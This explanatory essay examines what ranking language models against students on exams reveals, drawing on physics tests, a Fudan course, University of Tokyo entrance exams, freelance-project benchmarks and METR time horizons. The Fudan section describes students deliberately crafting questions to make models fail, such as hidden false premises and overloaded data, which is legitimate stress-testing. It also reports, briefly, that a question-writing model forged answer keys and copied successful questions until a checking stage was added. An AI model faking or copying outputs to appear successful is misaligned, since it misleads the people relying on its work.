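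The question was meant to test relative velocity, but GPT-5.2 got it wrong because it misread the drawing. In its written reasoning, it described the drone as flying partly along the river, then applied the correct physics to that mistaken path. Under the one-parameter model, anyone above the class average should have had a better than 84 percent chance of answering correctly.

The comparison was a little unfair to GPT-5.2, because the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode to keep one technical setting equal across the models. With reasoning on, it averaged 85 to 86 percent, and its success rate on a question about a falling pendulum rose from 60 to 100 percent. The test conditions therefore account for some of the odd pattern, but not for the drone question, where the model still misread the drawing and scored close to zero.

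Students and models also differ in their wrong answers. Students' wrong answers to a question are usually spread over several options, while each model tends to repeat the same one. On seven questions, GPT-5.2 chose one particular wrong answer in more than a fifth of its runs, and in all seven that answer differed from the students' most common mistake. A physics teacher can often identify a student's misconception from a wrong answer, but these seven answers would be a poor guide to what GPT-5.2 had misunderstood.

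### An exam designed to defeat models

Xiao Yanghua of Fudan University in Shanghai based a final exam on the differences between models and students. In June 2026, each of the 51 students in his data mining course submitted ten calculation questions for three AI models to answer. According to a Shanghai news report, 上观新闻's *4名大学生让AI考0分，复旦肖仰华：学生能力差距正被AI拉大* (2026), every question had to draw on the course material and have one correct answer, and students had to be able to solve their own questions.

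Students earned 60 marks for writing ten acceptable questions. Each wrong answer from a model added 1.5 marks for DeepSeek V4-Flash, 2 for MiniMax M2.7 and 3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the three, up to a total of 100. Fifty of the 51 students wrote at least one question that a model answered wrongly. Four wrote a set of questions on which one of the models scored zero, but Claude never scored zero on any student's set. The class average was 85.7.

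The students found several kinds of weakness:

- Wu Handong wrote questions with so much data that they almost filled the space a model has for its input. The models had no tools for exact calculation, and overlooking one value spoiled the answer.
- Wen Jiacheng wrote ten multiple-choice questions that each lacked an essential assumption. The correct answer was always E, "none of the above", but the models tended to pick a definite answer.
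- Li Yujia, a journalism student, wrote a question that depended on two quantities and led the models to concentrate on one of them.
- Xie Jinshu built a system in which another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, wrote the questions. At first it forged answer keys and copied successful questions, so he added a checking stage, and after four days he had ten usable questions.

Yan Shiyi, who studies English, also hid false premises in her questions. She explains in *复旦大学这场“人考AI”的竞赛，谁赢了？* (陈, 2026) that people who can't solve a problem start to wonder whether something is wrong with it, while the models kept calculating.

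The exam shows that people can deliberately find questions that they can solve and a strong model can't, but not how often such questions occur in an ordinary exam. The students had almost a month to search and could use any tools, so they were in a much better position than someone sitting a test. No other students tried the questions under exam conditions. Many people would lose track of a huge table without a computer, and some would miss a hidden false premise.

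Xiao describes the failures as bugs that developers can locate and fix. If they do, future models will get more of these questions right, but students with the same incentive will look for other weaknesses. For premise 6, it matters which kind of question the models failed. According to Xiao, low-scoring students had mostly changed the numbers in textbook exercises, which the models solved easily. A ranking based on such exercises would have missed the weaknesses that the other students found.

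### Tests on which models resemble students

Some evidence supports premise 6. In the Peking programming final, mostly the same problems were hard for models and students. *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* (Liu, Bhandari and Pardos, 2024) reports a similar pattern in algebra. The researchers gave each of six models 20 questions on linear equations 150 times and compared the results with those of American undergraduates.

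One paper concludes that 50 model respondents produce question statistics similar to those of 50 undergraduates. The question difficulties estimated from GPT-3.5's answers had a rank correlation of 0.87 with those estimated from the full student sample. For a group of 50 undergraduates the correlation was 0.89, but that group had an advantage because it was part of the full sample. The questions that were hard for students on this test also tended to be hard for GPT-3.5.

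GPT-3.5 matched the students better in ranking the questions by difficulty than in estimating how difficult each one was. Its estimates were typically off by 1.9 units, enough to make a question that half the students can solve look like one that only 13 percent can. The other models agreed less with the students. For Llama 3 the ordinary correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.83 for GPT-3.5.

Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 had nearly the same average ability on the students' scale, 0.37 and 0.27, or about the 65th and 61st percentiles. Ranking them in the class would have placed them close together without showing that only GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses resembled the students'.

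*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) later found less agreement when it tested 18 models on reading, American history and economics. Agreement was highest on reading questions for intermediate learners of English, where the correlation between a model's confidence in the correct answer and the students' success ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. On some history questions for nine- and ten-year-olds, the correlation was negative for some models, which tended to be more confident on questions that the children found harder. All 18 were fairly small open models that had to pick an answer without reasoning first, so current models could give different results.

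He-Yueya and colleagues provide a standard for judging such correlations. In their mathematics data, the difficulties estimated from two separate groups of children correlated at 0.93. When the researchers told language models to act as particular children, the best correlation was only about 0.58, and GPT-4's was 0.20.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) reviews this research and concludes that the agreement "varies widely across content domains and tests". Its own experiment used 15 problems on subtracting fractions, which 536 middle-school students had done. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.0 Flash to predict a typical answer and told it nothing else about the students, the problems' order of difficulty for the model had a correlation of 0.24 with their order for the students. The correlation rose to between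 0.86 and 0.90 when the researchers described which skills each imaginary student had mastered.

The rise shows that the model can imitate students with gaps in their knowledge, but the model may not have the same gaps when it isn't imitating them. The low starting figure is also ambiguous, because models in this experiment tended to be too accurate. If a model gets nearly everything right, its few errors reveal little about which questions it finds hard, and the correlation can be low by chance.

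As models improve, more of them will get full marks on exams. When a model does, nobody can tell from its answers whether the exam measured the same ability in it as in the students. To find out, a researcher would need harder questions that both the model and the best students sometimes get wrong.

### A correct solution is still correct

A correct solution is still correct whatever produced it. A controller that keeps an aircraft stable works equally well whether a language model or a student designed it. An employer who needs the controller has no reason to ask whether the model's abilities are organised like a student's.

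Human exams can reveal something about language models even if measurement invariance does not hold. Invariance does not affect whether the model solved 20 of these 22 problems, or whether it solved more of them than 60 of the 71 students did. A scale based on students' results can also be useful without it. Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, note that fixing the question difficulties from human data allows a comparison "without assuming that humans and LLMs share the construct".

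Multiple-choice tests complicate the comparison slightly, because choosing the right option doesn't always require a correct solution. On a question in the relativity test about a liquid on a slope, Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of 30 runs but chose the right option every time, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options. A marker who saw only its choices would have given it full marks despite the mistake.

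A claim about ability is also meant to cover questions that nobody has asked yet, and the correctness of past solutions does not help support that part of the claim. In the relativity test, only about 31 percent of the students solved the falling-pendulum problem, while about 84 percent solved the drone problem. A teacher who saw a student solve the pendulum problem would confidently expect the same student to solve the drone problem. But Gemini 3 Pro solved the pendulum problem in all 30 runs and the drone problem in only 12.

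The model's pendulum solutions are worth as much as a student's, but they don't justify the same expectation about the drone. To learn which skills go together in a model, someone has to test it, or very similar models, on many kinds of questions.

A researcher who has each student's answers can at least check whether the model's errors fall mostly on the questions that students also found hard. If they do, a single rank describes the model reasonably well. If they don't, it is better to report results separately for each kind of question, such as those with and without drawings. When test designers compare groups of people, they usually drop the questions that favour one group. In the chemistry test, that would mean dropping 10 of the 22 questions, and the chatbots' lead would grow from 5 points to 12. The comparison would also leave out the students' weaknesses and the chatbots', although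 both are part of how good they are at chemistry.

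## What a class rank predicts outside the course

People mostly care about a model's exam results as a sign of what it could do later, on work outside the course. Premise 7 is that the ability behind the rank carries over to such work. Test designers use the term "predictive validity" for the degree to which a test result predicts later performance. Most AI benchmarks offer little evidence of it, since Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10 percent of those they reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

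### Why a student's rank is informative

People who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites research that found an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between such tests. The formula for predicting a second marker's marks also works for a second course. If marks in the two courses have a correlation of 0.5, the best prediction for a student who came 17th of 71 is 26th place among the same classmates, and about two times in three the student will finish between 9th and 50th. One rank is therefore only a modest guide to another, and a whole transcript is a better one. If all pairs of courses have a correlation of 0.5, a student's average mark in 20 courses has a correlation of 0.69 with the mark in the 21st.

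A rank also partly reflects how well a student learns. In September most students in a control systems course can't design a controller. By December the student who came 17th has learned to do it better than most classmates, from the same lectures and in the same time. An employer who needs someone to pick up unfamiliar software may care more about this ability to learn than about control systems. The rank also reflects months of turning up and meeting deadlines.

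A language model did most of its learning before the course began, and taking the exam doesn't change it. Its rank shows what it already knows and can work out, but not how quickly it would learn the next subject. Ilić and Gignac raise a similar doubt. In earlier work, Gignac argued that language models may show "artificial achievement" instead of intelligence, which he and a co-author define by performance on novel tasks. The 2023 study doesn't settle the question.

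Researchers could measure a model's learning directly by writing a short textbook on an invented subject, testing a model and some students before and after they read it, and comparing the gains. An ordinary class ranking doesn't include this comparison. Answering an exam in five minutes also doesn't show that a model can keep a month-long project on track. The correlation across subjects is therefore the main remaining reason to expect a model's rank to predict its performance outside the course.

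### The case against professional exams

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023) that even a very good exam result shows little about a model's ability to do professional work. They wrote it soon after OpenAI announced GPT-4's results on the bar exam and other tests.

Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021. Given easy problems from the contest website Codeforces, it regularly solved those from before 5 September 2021 and none from after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could supply a link to the contest where the problem had appeared. OpenAI had checked its exams for contamination by searching the training data for 50-character extracts from the questions, but this method would miss a question with the names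 and numbers changed.

They think exam questions in the training data can make a score misleading even if none of them is on the exam, so a better search would not have satisfied them. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. A model that has read thousands of old questions can therefore do well on a new one with much shallower reasoning than a human candidate would need. Its score may accurately predict how it will do on next year's bar exam and still overstate how useful it will be in a law firm.

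Narayanan and Kapoor also object that professional exams give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills, which are harder to test. This favours language models. Suppose knowledge counts for 70 percent of an exam but 30 percent of the job, and practical skill counts for the rest of each. A model that scores 95 for knowledge and 50 for skill gets 81.5 on the exam, while a candidate who scores 75 for both gets 75. With the job's weights, the model's score falls to 63.5 and the candidate's stays at 75.

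They recommended testing models on real professional tasks and, better still, studying professionals who use AI in their work.

The contamination evidence is strong for GPT-4 on Codeforces, but they could not repeat the test on most of the other exams because they had no clean way to separate the questions by date. They also acknowledged that OpenAI appeared to have used a fresh bar exam. The suggestion that models get by on shallow reasoning looks less plausible now. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 helped to solve two open problems in black hole physics during testing before its release. The solutions to those problems were not in any training data. The argument about weights doesn't depend on how good the models are, because an exam that leaves out half of a job can't show how well anyone does that half.

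### Correlations among models

However, some evidence suggests that a language model's score on one test predicts its score on another better than it would if the model had memorised each subject separately. Ilić and Gignac compared 591 language models on the same 12 tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, history, law and common-sense reasoning. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73. A single general factor explained 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in studies of people.

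The research group Epoch AI found the same median correlation, 0.73, among benchmarks that included newer and harder ones. The median was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that a single dimension captured about half of the variation in benchmark scores.

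These correlations are higher than the human ones partly because the models differ so much in age and size. A group of people aged from 5 to 25 would also show very high correlations between spelling and arithmetic. Suppose that among models of one generation, scores on two tests are completely unrelated, but each new generation does better on everything. If V is the variance between generations and S is the variance within them, the correlation across all the models is

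r = V/(V + S)

This gives 0.73 when V is 2.7 times S. A correlation can therefore be strong across a mixed collection of models and absent among the models that someone might choose between today. Epoch AI gives a similar warning. One of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Many of the models in Ilić and Gignac's sample were altered versions of one another, although removing near-duplicates hardly changed the results. None of the 12 tests measured spatial ability. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two short sets of elementary mathematics questions, while knowledge of law and ethics had a correlation of 0.98 with knowledge of health. The length and format of a test may affect its correlations as much as its subject does. All 12 tests consist of short questions, so high correlations between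 them are not evidence that any of them predicts performance on work that takes a week.

How well an exam result predicts performance on other work depends on why the general factor exists. The Epoch AI analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so a developer who improves it improves the model even at tasks nobody had in mind. An exam result would then predict performance on unfamiliar work. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. An exam result would then predict performance only on work that the developer had also trained the model to do.

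Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. The analysis finds a little evidence for the contingent one in a second, weaker dimension, which separates models that are good at working as agents from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The dimension is called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were at one end. Such a dimension would be expected if a company's priorities shaped its models' strengths, but it was barely distinguishable from noise.

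### Two groups, two lines

Even a perfect correlation among models would not show that a model resembles the student at its rank. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that general intelligence, in the psychological sense, describes how abilities correlate and not simply how many there are. Nor does a correlation fix the level of performance, as these invented results show:

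| Exam mark | Projects completed by a model with this mark (%) | Projects completed by a student with this mark (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 30 |
| 70 | 6 | 50 |
| 90 | 10 | 70 |

The correlation between exam marks and the share of projects completed is 1 among the models and 1 among the students, so exam marks perfectly predict which of two models will complete more projects. But a teacher who knows only students would expect a model with 90 marks to complete 70 percent of the projects, when it actually completes 10 percent.

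The numbers could just as well be reversed, with models doing far better outside the exam than students with the same mark. Premise 7 holds only if the exam mark has the same relation to work outside the exam in both groups, which is measurement invariance applied to that work. Checking this requires measuring both models and people on that work as well.

### First place in the entrance exams

In early 2026, LifePrompt, a Tokyo AI company, gave that year's University of Tokyo entrance exam to three language models, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large chain of exam preparation schools, marked the written answers. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both beat the highest human score in Science III, the track that leads to medicine. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored above the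 pass mark in every track. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT ‘passes’ U. of Tokyo’s entrance exam with top score* (2026) also gives the result for humanities. The last row of the table gives figures from Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* for the Common Test, a national exam that applicants take first.

| Exam | Model | Model's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
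| Tokyo, science | GPT-5.2 | 503 of 550 | 453 (highest) |
| Tokyo, science | Gemini 3 Pro | 496 of 550 | 453 (highest) |
| Tokyo, humanities | GPT-5.2 | 452 of 550 | 434 (highest) |
| Common Test | GPT-5.2 | 96.9 of 100 | 58.1 (estimated average) |

Brazilian results are similar, though the comparison is looser. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested 20 models on 4,515 multiple-choice questions from five Brazilian entrance exams. One was the ENEM, the national exam, which more than four million students took in 2024. On that year's exam, all 20 models beat the student baseline in languages, humanities and natural sciences. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell below it only in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 percent in languages and at least 94 percent in every area.

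Godoy left out all questions with figures, and the exams were public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A model's success on the ENEM was also a poor predictor of its success even on another entrance exam. The models averaged 86.2 percent on ENEM questions but only 61.4 percent on those from the IME, a military engineering institute.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for. It contains 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for pay. The projects include architecture, product design, video, game development and data analysis. The freelancers took a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median price was $200.

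An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Evaluators then compare it with the freelancer's work and decide whether it meets the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that meet both conditions. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94 percent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private to prevent contamination.

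In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or about six projects. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic, which would be 95 of the 230 private projects.

The 2.5 percent rate was good evidence that a high exam rank didn't make a model a competent freelancer, but much weaker evidence that the model was less capable than the students it had beaten. Models of 2025 were already beating Brazilian students on exams, but those students would probably have failed nearly all of the projects too. So would the best applicant to the University of Tokyo, who is typically about 18 and has never designed a building or animated a film. The freelancers, by contrast, had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the platform that most of them came from. To find out whether the students were more capable, researchers would have to give them the same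 projects.

The standard for each project is the work of the particular freelancer who did it. Another freelancer with the same brief would sometimes fall short of that standard, so human freelancers in general would not score 100. The rate also does not mean that Claude Fable 5.2 did 41.3 percent of each job. The index excludes projects that required dealing with a client or working in a team.

A class ranking could not have recorded the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent, because GPT-5.2 already ranked above every human candidate in Tokyo in early 2026 and no later model can place higher than first. *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (Jung, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 correctly answered all 74 English reading and mathematics questions from the new South Korean university entrance exam when a reporter gave them to it in November 2026. On the Remote Labor Index,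 Anthropic reports a completion rate of about 21 percent for Opus 5.5, roughly half that of Fable 5.2. With 230 projects, a difference of 20 percentage points is nearly five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The Korean questions hide this difference through a ceiling effect, because Fable 5.2 could at best have tied with Opus 5.5 on them.

### Capability in hours

The nonprofit evaluator METR compares models with people in another way. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates the difficulty of each by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. A simple version of the curve is

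P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When t equals h, P is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80 percent chance on a task that takes a person a little under 7 hours, and a 20 percent chance on one that takes 108. The horizon has nothing to do with how long the model itself runs, which may be minutes.

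The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. Unlike a class rank, which stops at first place, a horizon measured in hours can keep rising as long as someone can find longer tasks.

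Long tasks with measured human times are hard to find. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks and had estimated the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. Claude Opus 4.6 then had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but measuring human times for such tasks remains expensive because someone has to spend days doing them.

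The update also included tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who had criticised exam results in 2023, welcomed the more open-ended tests and said the models' weakness on them didn't surprise him.

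A time horizon doesn't automatically carry over to other work either. If the formula with β = 1 applied to freelance projects, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have at least a 70 percent chance of completing each project shorter than the median of 11.5 hours, and it would complete more than half of all the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent. The horizon and the completion rate may come from different models, and β = 1 is only an illustration, but it isn't surprising that a horizon measured mostly on software is too optimistic for architecture and video. Like a rank, a horizon also relies on human difficulty being a reasonable guide to difficulty for a model.

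### Finding out which exams AI can pass

Class rankings are poor predictors of how well a model does freelance work. Their most practical use is to show an exam board or a teacher what a candidate could achieve by cheating with a model. The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026) reports that the top scorer in the country's national exam for tax accountants confessed in November 2026 to using generative AI. An exam board that had tested a few models on its own exam would at least have known that such a score was possible.

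A competitive exam with limited places admits candidates by rank, so its board needs to know whether a model would beat most of them. In an ordinary course, it only matters whether the model would reach the pass mark.

The result depends heavily on which product the board tests. On the Korean entrance exam, free ChatGPT got all 28 English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, while the free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right overall. A school that tried only free ChatGPT would have concluded that its mathematics exam was fairly safe. Jung's comparison didn't control for differences in settings and tools, but students don't use AI under controlled conditions either. A board should test the strongest product a candidate could buy and repeat the test for each new paper. The ranking doesn't measure how easily a candidate could use the product in a supervised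 room.

### Following successive models

A ranking also makes it simple to compare models over time, as with Codex and GPT-4 on the same Python exams. LifePrompt has made a similar comparison since 2024 by testing ChatGPT on Japan's Common Test without access to search engines. Inquirer reports that ChatGPT scored 66 percent in 2024, 91 percent in 2025 and 97 percent in 2026 on the subjects for one University of Tokyo track.

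The share of marks lost fell from 34 percent to 9 and then to 3, so each new model removed between two thirds and three quarters of the remaining errors. The gain in score shrank from 25 points to 6, but only 9 points were left to gain, so the smaller gain is not evidence that progress was slowing.

Some of the improvement was in how the models presented their answers. On the Tokyo science mathematics paper, ChatGPT scored 38 of 120 points in 2025 and full marks in 2026. The Asia Business Daily attributes the low 2025 score partly to mistakes and missing steps in the written explanations. The teachers who marked both years found the 2026 answers much closer to model solutions.

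LifePrompt uses a new exam each year, which avoids contamination but means that both the questions and the students change. If the class and its exam stay fixed, later models are more likely to have been trained on the exam. Researchers can avoid both problems by giving this year's exam to last year's model and the new one, as long as the developer still offers the old model. Both models then answer the same unseen questions and are ranked against the same students.

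Such a series can quickly stop being useful. ChatGPT failed the University of Tokyo's exams in 2024 and came top in 2026, according to Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*.

### Fresh questions and expert markers

Bean and colleagues found that 38.2 percent of the benchmarks they examined reused questions from human exams or other existing sources. Universities and exam boards, however, write new questions every year, and teachers know how to mark the answers. Students have to sit the exam anyway, so their results are available for comparison without recruiting anyone. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues had to recruit 358 freelancers and train people to judge the work.

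How fresh exam questions are depends largely on when the model is tested. Nagase, which runs the Toshin chain of exam preparation schools, tested three models on the University of Tokyo's own papers in February 2026, immediately after the candidates had finished, so no solutions could have spread online. Its staff wrote model answers and a marking scheme the same day. Nagase's *【東進調査】2026年東大二次試験、最新ＡＩが理三合格レベルを突破、９割に迫る。* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 all scored above 80 percent in both science and humanities.

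Nagase's results allow a rough check on LifePrompt's marking, because both companies tested GPT-5.2 on the same papers. The Common Test counts for 110 of the 550 points in University of Tokyo admissions. If GPT-5.2 earned about 107 of those, its humanities total of 452 implies about 78 percent on the university's own papers. Nagase's markers gave it at least 80 percent. The scores agree well, given that the companies used different marking schemes and perhaps different settings. But neither mark is official, and both companies have a commercial interest in AI.

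Expert marking also reveals faults that a multiple-choice test would miss, and comments on these faults are more useful to a developer than another first place. In Nagase's test, models had trouble reading diagrams, and Claude did the calculations for a region on a plane but could not draw it. In Japanese history, the models tended to summarise the sources instead of explaining them in the terms the examiners wanted. Kawaijuku's teachers gave GPT-5.2 only 25 percent in world history because it had the knowledge but connected it poorly, while Gemini got 80 percent.

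### A scale people already know

Most Japanese readers know how hard it is to get into Science III at the University of Tokyo, but few know what a benchmark score of 60 percent means. A ranking can therefore show the public, in one line, that models have improved enormously. Other scales are just as easy to misunderstand. Newsroom America notes that MIT Technology Review thought METR's original time horizon chart was often misinterpreted. Many people would take "27 hours" to mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours.

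The main danger of a class rank is that it is familiar, so readers apply what they know about human students to the model. A reader who hears that GPT-5.2 beat every humanities applicant to the University of Tokyo will infer that it is good at history, but it scored 25 percent in world history. A human applicant with that mark would be very unlikely to come first.

Newspapers could keep the familiar scale and reduce the misunderstanding by printing a result from real work beside it. For Claude Opus 5.5, they would report that it answered all 74 of the Korean exam questions correctly and completed about a fifth of the freelance projects.
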